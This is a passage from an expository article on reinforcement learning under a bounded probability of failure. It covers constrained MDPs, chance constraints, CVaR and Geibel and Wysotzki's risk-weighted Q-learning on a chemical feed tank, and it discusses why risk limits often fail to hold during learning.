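# Reinforcement learning with a bounded probability of failure, and why the bound does not hold while learning

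## What it means to bound the probability of failure

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer program, the agent, learns from experience to control something such as a robot or a chemical plant. At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The action changes the state, and chance may also affect the result. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Many tasks run in episodes, which begin in a starting state and end after a fixed time or in a terminal state, such as a landing or a crash. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. A policy's value is its expected return, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest value. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in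 which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

An agent that does not yet know what its actions do has to explore by trying some of them. A common method takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random action otherwise. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most such methods are "blind to the risk of actions". In helicopter control, one of their recurring examples, a random action can cause a crash.

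In one group of methods, the user sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, and the method looks for the best policy that stays within that limit. Usually the limit applies only to the final policy, so policies tried during training may exceed it. This matters a great deal when training on a real machine, though little in a simulator.

### Risk as a probability and as an expected cost

An early and clear version of the idea comes from Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, a paper that first appeared in 2005. They mark out a set $\Phi$ of error states, states that count as failure and end the episode. The risk of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $x$ is the probability that an episode run with that policy ends in one of them:

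$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = P(\text{some } x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x).$$

The task is then to maximise the value of the policy subject to $\rho^{\pi}(x) \le \omega$, where $\omega$ is the user's risk limit.

Limiting the probability of failure avoids two difficulties that arise when failure is instead given a large negative reward. Geibel and Wysotzki consider a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes a threshold, where the return is the plant's yield. If an engineer subtracted a large sum for an explosion, the best policy would tend to avoid explosions, but nobody would know in advance what probability of explosion remained. It also seems wrong to Geibel and Wysotzki to express lost lives in units of yield.

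The probability has a convenient second form. Let a separate cost signal be 1 once, when the episode ends in an error state, and 0 at every other step. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, and the expected total is

$$1 \cdot \rho^{\pi}(x) + 0 \cdot (1-\rho^{\pi}(x)) = \rho^{\pi}(x).$$

So the risk is an expected sum, just as the value is, and methods that estimate one can estimate the other.

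The identity holds only if costs are not discounted and failure counts at most once per episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that is certain to fail at step 50 has a discounted risk of $0.9^{50}$, about 0.005, and would satisfy a limit of 0.01. If error states do not end the episode, the expected number of steps spent in them is only an upper bound on the probability of entering one. For example, if a robot enters a forbidden zone in one episode out of a hundred and stays there for ten steps, its risk is 0.01 but the expected count is 0.1. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) prove the general inequality in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and describe a method that uses the count instead of the probability. Such a method is cautious and may reject policies that the user would have accepted.

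### Limits on the mean, on a probability and on the tail

The 0/1 cost is a special case. In general a designer can attach any non-negative cost $c_t$ to each step, for wear or for distance over a speed limit, say, and require that the expected total stay below a threshold $d$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

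This is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, for which Wachi and colleagues cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book. It is one of the most popular formulations because, they explain, the constraint has the same structure as the objective, so existing theory and algorithms carry over.

With general costs, though, limiting the mean does little to limit the cost of any one episode. Suppose delivery robot A scrapes a wall in every episode, at a cost of 1, while delivery robot B causes no damage in 99 episodes out of 100 but causes damage with a cost of 100 in the remaining one. Both have a mean cost of 1, so both satisfy a constraint with $d = 1$.

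An optimal policy can meet a limit on expected damage and still do much more damage than that in some episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a task where the action "left" brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and "right" stops both. If expected damage may not exceed $c$, an optimal policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at each step. With $c = 5$, this probability is 5/6, so about 17% of episodes have no damage and about 16% have damage of 10 or more. A policy that goes left exactly five times and then right earns the same expected reward, with damage of 5 every time.

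A chance constraint limits a probability directly. In the form closest to Geibel and Wysotzki's, the state must remain in a permitted set $\mathcal{C}$ over the whole episode, from step 0 to step $T$, with at least a given probability:

$$P_{\pi}(s_t \in \mathcal{C} \text{ for all } t = 0,\dots,T) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ serves as the risk limit $\omega$. The words "for all" matter because the probability of failing at some point in an episode can be much larger than the probability of failing at any one step. Poupart (2025), in a university lecture on constrained reinforcement learning, distinguishes limits on each step from limits on the episode's total. If each of 100 steps fails independently with probability 0.01, every step meets a limit of 0.01, but the episode fails with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%.

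One can also bound the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026). If the threshold is 10 and the probability must stay below 0.005, robot A passes and robot B fails.

Markov's inequality converts a limit on the mean cost into a limit on the probability of a high cost. If costs are never negative and average at most 1, then at most 1% of episodes can cost 100 or more, and robot B is exactly at that limit. To guarantee through the mean alone that at most one episode in a thousand costs that much, the user would have to set $d = 0.1$, which also excludes robot A, even though it never does anything worse than scrape a wall. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms, that a suitable expected-cost constraint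 can imply a chance constraint but the two are not equivalent.

Probabilities of rare events are hard to estimate. If the true failure rate is one in a thousand, about 37% of 1,000-episode batches contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. Tangri and Calliess find that estimators built on a 0/1 failure signal become unstable as the permitted probability shrinks, and they replace the probability with a bound computed from the cost's mean and variance. *BCPPO* (2026) keeps the limit on mean cost and adds a penalty where several learned cost predictors disagree, partly because rare events leave some states and actions with little data.

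A chance constraint has a blind spot of its own. It treats an episode that costs 100 and one that costs a million alike, since both lie beyond the threshold. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size into account: it is the average cost over the worst given fraction of episodes. Write $q_u$ for the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_{\alpha}^{1} q_u \, du,$$

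and with $\alpha = 0.95$ this averages the worst 5%. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) credits the general definition to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002). For robot B, one fifth of the worst 5% of episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, which gives 20.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | always 1 | 100 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 |
| Mean cost | 1 | 1 |
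| Probability that the cost exceeds 10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 20 |

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits CVaR instead of the mean for a similar reason. CVaR is still an average, taken over the worst fraction of episodes, so single episodes can exceed the limit. The user has to choose that fraction as well as the limit.

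If the only cost is a 1 counted once on failure, the expected cost equals the probability of failure. When costs of different sizes, or repeated small costs, are added into one sum, the expected cost no longer determines that probability.

### Other things that "risk-sensitive" can mean

Much of the literature uses "risk" for the spread or the bad end of the return and pays no attention to error states. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, go through the main variants. One penalises or limits the variance of the return $R$. Another maximises an exponential utility,

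$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \approx E[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R),$$

where the approximation holds for small $\beta$ and a negative $\beta$ makes the criterion cautious. (García and Fernández give the sign both ways in different places; for a return that one wants to maximise, negative is the cautious one.)

A policy with low variance can still have high risk in Geibel and Wysotzki's sense. If a policy drives straight into an error state at the same speed in every episode, its return has no variance, but its risk is 1. A criterion that penalizes variance also penalizes a policy for unexpectedly good episodes.

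The worst-case criterion ranks policies only by the worst return that can occur. García and Fernández reproduce an example of Matthias Heger's in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, and another has 310 for both (omitting a term common to all four numbers). Choosing the second policy, as the criterion requires, lowers the expected return by 1 and raises the worst case by 266, which most people would accept. The criterion works less well when something terrible is possible under every policy. Geibel and Wysotzki's test problem is a grid on which each move goes astray with probability 0.21. All policies therefore have the same worst outcome, and the criterion cannot rank them even though their risks differ. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) judge the worst-case approach typically too restrictive.

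### A price on risk

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to replace the constraint with a penalty. One maximises the value minus $\lambda$ times the risk, $V^{\pi} - \lambda\rho^{\pi}$, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts $\lambda$ until the risk is within the limit.

Suppose a safe policy has value 0.4 and risk 0, and a fast policy has value 1.0 and risk 0.02. The fast policy on its own exceeds the risk limit of 0.01. With a penalty of 20 per unit of risk, the fast policy scores $1.0 - 20 \times 0.02 = 0.6$, which is higher than the safe policy's 0.4. With a penalty of 40 it scores 0.2, which is lower, and with a penalty of 30 the two policies tie.

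The best permitted choice is to toss a coin before each episode and follow the fast policy on heads and the safe policy on tails. This mixture has risk 0.01, exactly at the limit, and value 0.7. But no multiplier on the risk makes it the only best choice. At a multiplier of 30, every mixture of the two policies scores 0.4 after the risk penalty, including the fast policy alone, and at any other multiplier one of the pure policies is strictly better. A learner that raises the multiplier after violations and lowers it otherwise may therefore swing between the two policies. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that, in general, the solution of the constrained problem is one of many maximisers at the right multiplier, and the others need not satisfy the constraint.

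In one version of a small example in the post, three quarters of episodes start in the state where the two objectives conflict. The best permitted policy randomises there and has value 0.5, while the best permitted deterministic policy has value 0.25. The post grants that random choices are hard to justify where somebody must answer for each decision. In the coin-toss example, half of all episodes run under a policy with twice the permitted risk, and an operator may not care that the average risk meets the bound. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only deterministic policies, for efficiency and predictability, and their algorithm weights value against risk much as a multiplier does. Of the two policies above, that restriction leaves only the safe one, which has value 0.4.

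Using a fixed penalty for failure amounts to fixing $\lambda$. In the example, a designer who subtracts 25 for each crash has implicitly set $\lambda = 25$ and gets the fast policy, which has a risk of 0.02.

### Before the first action, during learning, after learning

A sentence such as "the probability of failure is at most 0.01" needs a policy and a date. Three moments are worth keeping apart.

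A guarantee before the first action comes from knowledge already in hand. If engineers have a model of the system they trust, they can compute a policy and its risk before anything moves. A guarantee during learning covers every policy that the agent executes from the first trial on. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for all } n = 0, 1, 2, \dots,$$

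where $\pi_n$ is the policy used in episode $n$ and $J_c$ its expected total cost on the true system. A guarantee after learning covers the final policy only.

Most algorithms for constrained MDPs have guarantees only after learning, or none at all. Wachi and colleagues tabulate representative algorithms up to 2023. Among those that learn by interaction under an expected-cost constraint, only DOPE has a proven guarantee during training; five have one only after convergence, and the other twelve have neither. The chance-constraint methods in the same table do have guarantees during training, but these can depend on strong assumptions. One method, for example, assumes that the system is linear and its dynamics are known. In 2026, Vignola and colleagues and Mestres and colleagues still described the lack of guarantees during learning as a general weakness of common methods.

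The difference between bounding risk during learning and bounding it only afterward can be large. If 1,000 training episodes have an average risk of 0.2, about 200 of them will fail, even if the final policy has a risk of 0.01 and meets its guarantee.

Vignola and colleagues note that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Their own method assumes a prior model whose error has a known bound, and at least one policy that keeps its expected cost below the limit by a margin under every system within that bound. A guarantee during learning therefore requires a guarantee before the first action, based on prior knowledge that may come from a simulator or from earlier data. An agent that learns the risk only from its own failures must first fail repeatedly, which is García and Fernández's objection to Geibel and Wysotzki's method.

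Even a guarantee during learning is weaker than it may sound. If 1,000 policies each run once with a failure probability of exactly 0.01, the expected number of failures is still ten. The guarantee itself typically holds only with high probability, so it involves both a risk limit and a confidence that the policies meet it. Mestres and colleagues prove a result of this type. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a margin. This margin shrinks as the agent runs more episodes per update, but only to a floor set by the bias of the estimates. If the first policy is unsafe, the excess over the limit decays towards the same margin. The confidence falls in proportion to the number of updates. If the guarantee is allowed a 0.0001 probability of failing at each update, the confidence after 1,000 updates is 90%.

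### Two senses of "online"

Papers also disagree about what it means to learn online. Wachi and colleagues call learning online when the agent interacts with an environment as it learns, and offline when it learns from a fixed set of data collected earlier. Geibel and Wysotzki likewise call their algorithm online and say it uses "simulated or actual experiences". García and Fernández use the word more narrowly, for robots that learn on the real hardware rather than in simulators. Mistakes during learning have real consequences only in this narrower sense, when the agent learns on the real system while it is in use.

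An algorithm that learns in a simulator can therefore be online in the wide sense without putting anything at risk until deployment. A guarantee that holds only after learning may be all the user needs, provided that the simulator is close enough to the real system for the measured risk to carry over. Offline learning also puts nothing at risk before deployment, but the user must still ask whether the data support the claim about the final policy.

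A result from Mestres and colleagues shows roughly how far apart the two settings are. With a chance constraint at $\delta = 0.01$, a sampling error of 0.01 in the estimated probability and the allowance of 0.0001 above, their condition for the number of episodes per update comes to about 200,000, not counting what the gradient estimates need. This number is sufficient even in the worst case, and the implementation they tested departs from some of the theorem's assumptions. They trained the policies in simulation and then transferred them to a humanoid robot and a small drone. Running 200,000 episodes on the humanoid itself at the permitted risk would mean about 2,000 failures for a single policy update.

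## A feed tank controlled under a limit on risk

*Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) proposed an algorithm for finding a good policy within a risk limit, for problems with finitely many states, some of them "fatal". Geibel and Wysotzki then extended it to continuous states and tested it on a tank in a chemical plant. Process engineers had already solved a simple version of the tank problem from a known model, so a policy learned by trial and error can be compared with one computed in advance.

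### The tank and its constraint

A distillation column separates two substances and runs best when its feed arrives at a steady rate. Upstream of the column stands a tank that collects two fluctuating inflows. At each of 16 time steps the controller sets the tank's outflow $F(t)$, which should stay close to 0.8. In the simple version only the level $y$ matters. It starts at 0.4 and follows

$$y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.1\,\big(F_{\Sigma}(t) - F(t)\big),$$

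where $F_{\Sigma}(t)$ is the total inflow, which is random. The controller tries to minimise the sum of the squared deviations $(F(t)-0.8)^2$ while keeping the level between 0.25 and 0.75:

$$P\big(0.25 \le y(t) \le 0.75 \text{ for all } t = 1,\dots,16\big) \ge p.$$

This is a joint chance constraint, because one probability covers all 16 steps together. The user chooses $p$, and the risk limit is $\omega = 1-p$.

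The changing inflow makes the level hard to control. The mean inflow begins at 1.8, falls to 0.2 for several steps and ends at 1.2. If the outflow stayed at 0.8, the average level would rise to 0.74 after four steps and later fall to 0.32. Each inflow has a standard deviation of only 0.05, but neighbouring inflows have a correlation of 0.95, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. A calculation from these figures gives a probability of about 30% that the level is above 0.75 after the fourth step alone.

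Releasing 0.85 instead of 0.8 in each of the first four steps would cut that probability to about 6% and add $4 \times 0.05^2 = 0.01$ to the cost. But the tank would also be emptier later. The probability that the level is below 0.25 after step 14 would rise from about 13% to about 21%, unless the controller also released less in the second half, which would add further to the cost.

### Solving the linear version from a known model

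Li, Wendt and colleagues (2002), in *Optimal operation of distillation processes under uncertain inflows*, modelled the tank's inflows as Gaussian, with known means and correlations. The level at any step is the starting level plus a weighted sum of inflows minus a weighted sum of outflows, so the 16 levels are jointly Gaussian too. Changing the outflows shifts the average levels but not the spread around them. The probability in the constraint then depends only on the 16 outflows, and a computer can search for the cheapest set that keeps it above $p$.

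According to Geibel and Wysotzki, Li and colleagues turned the problem into an ordinary nonlinear program and solved it by sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly solves a simpler quadratic problem around the current solution. They used simulation to estimate how the probability changes with each outflow.

The result is a schedule of 16 outflows that an engineer can compute, along with its guarantee, before opening a valve. The guarantee is only as good as the model of the inflows. Li and colleagues report that a schedule can satisfy the constraint with a probability as high as 0.999. Because the schedule is fixed, the valve opens by the same amount at step 10 whether the tank is nearly full or nearly empty. An operator could recompute the schedule at each step from the measured level, an option that Geibel and Wysotzki mention but do not pursue.

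The calculation also assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian inflows. Without these assumptions, the problem becomes difficult, and Geibel and Wysotzki see a learning method as useful in that case.

### Two estimates and one weight

Their learner only has to run episodes, real or simulated, and observe the results, so it needs no equations for the tank. At each step it receives the reward $-(F-0.8)^2$. If the level leaves the permitted range, the episode ends with a risk signal of 1. The learner then receives no penalty for deviations in the remaining steps, so the reward alone gives it no reason to avoid failure.

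The algorithm is a variant of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates, for each state $x$ and action $u$, the expected return from taking $u$ in $x$ and following the learned policy afterwards. Geibel and Wysotzki keep two such estimates: $Q(x,u)$ for the return and $\bar Q(x,u)$ for the probability of ending in an error state. A weight $\xi \ge 0$ combines them into

$$Q_{\xi}(x,u) = \xi\, Q(x,u) - \bar Q(x,u),$$

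and the policy takes the action with the highest $Q_{\xi}$, with ties going to the higher $Q$. At the level of whole policies, the learner is maximising $\xi V^{\pi} - \rho^{\pi}$. Dividing by $\xi$ turns this into the penalised criterion $V^{\pi} - \lambda \rho^{\pi}$ with $\lambda = 1/\xi$.

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Set $\xi = 0$. Only the risk estimate counts, so the learner looks for the policy with the lowest risk.
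2. Run episodes. After each step from $x$ to $x'$, with action $u$, reward $r$ and risk signal $\bar r$, find the action $u^*$ with the highest $Q_{\xi}$ in $x'$ and update both estimates:

$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,u) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma\, Q(x',u^*)\big),$$
$$\bar Q(x,u) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar Q(x,u) + \alpha\big(\bar r + \bar Q(x',u^*)\big).$$

3. Once the policy has become stable, compare its estimated risk with $\omega$. If even the lowest risk is above the limit, the learner has found no permitted policy.
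4. Otherwise raise $\xi$ a little, reset the learning rate $\alpha$ to 1, let it shrink again, and continue from the current estimates.
5. Stop when the estimated risk passes $\omega$, and keep the last policy that met the limit.

Both updates use the same action $u^*$, so the two estimates describe the same policy. If the risk update instead used the safest next action, the risk estimate would be too low.

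Suppose the tank is nearly full. An outflow of 1.05, the largest permitted, has a cost of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ and leaves an estimated risk of 0.05. An outflow of 0.8 has no cost and leaves an estimated risk of 0.30. If later costs are equal, the learner chooses 1.05 when the weight $\xi$ is 0 and switches to 0.8 once $\xi$ exceeds 4, because $0.0625\,\xi$ is then greater than the 0.25 difference in risk.

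Raising $\xi$ from zero is equivalent to starting with an infinite penalty on failure and lowering it. If the estimates were exact, every policy before the last would stay within the limit. Few other searches over a multiplier have this property, since many start with a low penalty and raise it after violations.

### A grid as a first test

Geibel and Wysotzki first ran the algorithm on their 6×6 grid. The 11 squares along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is near the bottom-left corner, next to two error states, and the other is in the top-right corner. Reaching either goal earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a nearer goal is worth more. The risk is not discounted. Geibel and Wysotzki required the risk to be at most $\omega = 0.13$ from every starting square outside the error states.

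The policy with the lowest risk meets the limit from every square and has an estimated mean value of 0.442. From square (3,3) it sends the agent to the distant goal, although the near one is only two moves away. The policy with the highest value reaches 0.46 but exceeds the limit from two squares. The algorithm stopped at $\xi = 0.64$ with a policy that lies between these two and meets the limit everywhere. The values of the two extreme policies differ by only 0.018, or about 4%, so the grid illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show much benefit from it.

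Geibel and Wysotzki also trained a version that discounts risk at the same rate as reward, and it produced the same policy. In that version, the weighted criterion has the same optimal policies as the original reward with $1/\xi$ subtracted on entering an error state. A designer could thus have obtained this policy from ordinary reinforcement learning by subtracting about 1.56 for each failure, although nothing about the grid indicates that number.

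With different discounts for reward and risk, no single deterministic policy is best from every square, and Geibel and Wysotzki expected the learner to oscillate. It settled because the learning rate shrinks towards zero. Settling is weak evidence of success, because a shrinking learning rate stops the estimates changing whether or not they are correct.

### Results on the tank

For the tank, Geibel and Wysotzki trained two kinds of controller. One takes the time and the current level as input, so it can react to changes in the level. The other produces a fixed schedule, as Li and colleagues' method does. To learn a schedule, the agent needs more than the time step in its state, because the risk at step 6, for example, depends on how much water left the tank in steps 1 to 5. The state must include all past outflows, up to 15 numbers, which made learning harder.

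They repeated the learning ten times for each controller and estimated the risk and value of each resulting policy from 1,000 test runs. The table gives the squared deviation from 0.8, summed over an episode and averaged over the ten learning runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | Reacts to the level | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | no | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
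| Learned schedule | no | 0.0104 (0.000302) | 0.0622 (0.0047) |
| Learned feedback controller | yes | 0.00758 (0.00190) | 0.02 (0.00484) |

The feedback controller has less than half the deviation of Li and colleagues' schedule at $p = 0.9$ and about 38% less at $p = 0.8$. Much of this advantage probably comes from the feedback rather than the learning. A controller that measures the tank level can hold the outflow near 0.8 in most episodes and adjust it only when the level is high or low. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one does slightly better at $p = 0.8$ and clearly worse at $p = 0.9$.

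The figure of 0.0104 is odd because a learned schedule should not beat an optimal one, and Geibel and Wysotzki call their learned schedules suboptimal in general. Perhaps Li and colleagues' solution was not exactly optimal, or the learned schedule's true risk was a little over 0.2. Failed episodes may also have lowered the average, since they stop accumulating deviations. The published comparison lists the deviations but not the measured risks, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

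Even 1,000 test runs leave some doubt about a limit of 0.1. A policy with a true risk of 0.11 would have a failure rate of 0.1 or lower in about one batch out of six. Choosing $\xi$ adds to the problem. Estimated performance varied between weights, so for the feedback controller Geibel and Wysotzki preferred, among the weights with an estimated risk below $\omega$, the one with the highest value. Selecting from noisy estimates in this way favours policies whose risk the learner has underestimated. Fresh test runs can reveal this, provided nobody uses them to choose the policy.

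In the same experiments, Geibel and Wysotzki also ran the algorithm of Neuneier and Mihatsch, which adjusts for a different kind of risk, the variability of the return. At every setting of its caution parameter, the algorithm learned to keep the outflow at 0.8. This policy has a return of zero in every episode, which is the best possible and has no variance. But by the calculation above, the tank level exceeds the upper limit in roughly 30% of episodes or more.

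Because neighbouring inflows are similar, a level that has just risen quickly is likely to keep rising. Geibel and Wysotzki also tried adding the two previous levels to the state, which improved the combined score of value and risk for many values of $\xi$. The time and the current level therefore do not fully determine the risk, and a controller that receives only these must average over situations with different risks.

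The full problem adds the concentrations of the two substances, which must also stay within set ranges. The concentrations follow a nonlinear equation, and the controller can influence them only through the tank's level, because the same inflow alters the mixture less when the tank is full. Geibel and Wysotzki departed from the Gaussian assumption by giving the inflow concentrations two modes, one high and one low, and choosing between them at random at the start of each episode. The lowest risk the learner reached was 0.062, so a user who set the limit at 0.05 would have received no permitted policy. They expect that more measurements or a longer history would lower this minimum. They had no analytical solution for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much of the 0.062 is unavoidable in this plant and how much comes from imperfect learning.

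### How close the heuristic comes to the best policy

When the best solution mixes two policies, such as the safe and fast ones in the earlier example, raising $\xi$ makes the learner jump from one to the other. *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (Geibel, 2006) examines how much performance this loses in practice by comparing the weighted method with linear programming, which finds the optimal randomised policy under an expected-cost constraint if the model is known.

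The test problems were random MDPs with 2 to 50 states and 2 to 4 actions, built so that actions with high rewards tended to have high costs. Geibel varied each method's parameter and plotted the resulting values against the probability that an episode's total cost exceeded a threshold. Over 20 runs the weighted method performed about as well as linear programming, which surprised him. The linear programs rarely produced randomised policies, so the restriction to deterministic ones reduced performance only a little. He notes that one can construct problems by hand where it reduces performance more.

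He also tried a method that adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalises the agent for passing the threshold. This did much worse because it greatly increased the number of states. All the methods in the paper use the same discount factor for reward and cost, which avoids the earlier work's awkward combination of a discounted value and an undiscounted risk.

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives an efficient approximation algorithm for a broad class of constraints, including chance constraints. The algorithm finds a policy that achieves at least the value of the best permitted policy but may exceed the limit by a small amount $\epsilon$. McMahan also proves that no efficient algorithm can do better in general, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. These results concern the difficulty of computing a policy and do not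 address how many failures an agent causes while it gathers data.

The idea of stating a tolerable risk separately from the objective also remains current. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, argue that a single score hides the trade-off between safety and performance, even if the score is a probability of success. They write objectives as ω-regular properties, a class of conditions on whole runs that covers temporal logic, and combine them with constraints. (Their ω is a mathematical convention and has nothing to do with the risk limit.)

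### When the limit holds

The method is an online algorithm, so it can also learn from a real process. Suppose an operator connected the learner to a real tank and set $\omega = 0.1$.

At first the estimates are arbitrary. The policy at $\xi = 0$ minimises the estimated risk, but before any failures have occurred the estimate contains no information about the tank. Geibel and Wysotzki write that this phase leads to an approximately minimum-risk policy "after some time", and no limit applies during that time.

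Exploration adds risk that $\bar Q$ does not include, because $\bar Q$ estimates the risk of a policy that always takes the action that looks best. If the agent chose a random outflow in 5% of steps, about 56% of 16-step episodes would contain at least one random choice. The failure rate on the real tank could therefore exceed $\omega$ even if the estimated risk was accurate and below $\omega$. The risk limit does not prevent this, because it affects which policy the agent prefers but does not restrict the actions it tries. García and Fernández classify the method among those that change what the agent optimises rather than how it explores.

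Each time $\xi$ increases, the learning rate returns to 1, so in the table-based version the first update for a state and action replaces the old estimate with a single new observation. An estimated risk of 0.1 can become 0 or 1 after one step that ends an episode. The estimates settle as the learning rate falls, but until then the policy may choose actions based on very few observations.

The learner raises $\xi$ until a policy's estimated risk exceeds $\omega$, so it has to cross the limit to find it. To estimate the risk, it has to run the policy until learning has stabilised. Even a small increase in $\xi$ can raise the risk sharply, because the policy can change abruptly. On the tank, Geibel and Wysotzki deliberately went far past the limit. They trained policies for a wide range of weights, up to values where the controller just kept the outflow near 0.8, and chose among them afterwards.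 This is harmless in a simulation, but on a real tank it would mean running policies whose risk is several times the permitted 0.1.

Even for the final policy, the theory covers only special cases. For a fixed $\xi$ and finitely many states, the algorithm converges to an optimal policy for the weighted criterion if reward and risk have the same discount factor. If that factor is 1, as it must be for $\bar Q$ to equal the true probability of failure, convergence needs a further condition, and it is sufficient that every policy eventually ends the episode. With a discounted reward and an undiscounted risk, Geibel and Wysotzki only conjecture convergence, for problems in which no state can recur. Elsewhere they observed oscillations, though between "sensible policies without getting too bad in-between". The tank has continuous states, so it needs neural networks to represent the estimates, and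 they acknowledge that learning may then diverge.

Discounting the risk prevents the oscillations in finite problems, but it understates the risk. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with the discounted risk and using the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop. This keeps the final comparison with $\omega$ meaningful, but the agent still chooses actions by a measure that gives little weight to distant failures.

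For this reason, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022) do not discount the risk in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and they show how badly a natural alternative can behave. Their agent starts in a state with a hazard to its left and a second state to its right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. From the second state, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and falls back with probability 0.7. Every step carries a penalty of 1, so moving left is attractive because it ends the episode sooner. The limit on risk is 0.85, and the agent picks the best-valued action among those whose estimated risk is within this limit.

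If the current policy is to go right, then going left once and right ever after has a risk of 0.82. This is within the limit, so the learner changes its policy to going left. But always going left has a risk of 0.89, because the agent may return to the first state and take the dangerous action again. The learner therefore changes back, finds a risk of 0.82 for going left, and alternates forever between a permitted policy and a forbidden one. This cycle does not occur in Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm, because it compares weighted sums and does not apply the limit to single actions. But the example shows that a risk estimate that is correct under one policy can be wrong for the next. Lee and colleagues remove the instability with additional constraints and a learned model.

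Geibel and Wysotzki write that, compared with an exact method, "no a priori performance guarantee can be given" for theirs, although one can estimate the learned policy's performance afterwards. They report how the final controllers did in test runs, but not how many failures occurred while those controllers were learning. That number would not have mattered for their simulated tank, but the operator of a real one might need it to decide whether to use the method at all.

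An early criticism on this point came from Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, a group that included researchers at Siemens and wanted to train controllers on working plants. Their 2008 paper, *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, lists Geibel's 2001 paper among works that assume known dynamics or tolerate undesirable states during exploration. Geibel's algorithm uses no model, so the second description fits.

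They also call a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee to avoid damage from there, and they point out that this can be true before anything has gone wrong. The feed tank has such states. For example, when the level is 0.72 and the inflow is 1.5, even the largest permitted outflow leaves the next level at about 0.765, above the limit. To explore safely, an agent has to turn back before it reaches such a state.

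To make this possible, Hans and colleagues give the agent a backup policy that can lead it back to safe states, and an estimate of the worst reward that could follow each action. On a simulated gas turbine, the agent explored most of the safely reachable states without a damaging step, and the best policies learned from the data matched the optimal average reward of 1.166. The simulation was deterministic, which makes the task easier. The group also had to obtain the backup policy first. In one experiment they used an existing safe controller, and in the other they derived the policy from 324 steps recorded by a teacher.

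In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) present a method that protects a quadrotor while it learns. They consider Geibel and Wysotzki's formulation, maximum performance subject to a maximum risk, ideal and close to their own aims, but find that the algorithm's heuristic weighting gives no guarantees. The algorithm decides whether a policy is permitted by comparing $\omega$ with the learned estimate $\bar Q$, and for a tank with continuous states it provides no bound on the error in that estimate.

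## A planetary landing with a known model and a stopping problem without one

With a known model, a controller can respond to the system's state and still have a guarantee before it is used. Li and colleagues' tank schedule had a guarantee but ignored the level, while Geibel and Wysotzki's feedback controller responded to the level but had no guarantee. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) computes a landing policy that responds to the spacecraft's position, and it bounds the policy's probability of failure in advance. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar constraint, but its learner has no model and must estimate everything from episodes.

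Operators of space missions already state their limits as probabilities. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct each trajectory by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Operators cannot do this during the landing itself. Curiosity's descent in 2012 took 7 minutes, but a radio signal took 14 minutes to reach Earth.

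### One risk budget for the whole mission

Ono and colleagues describe the system by

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

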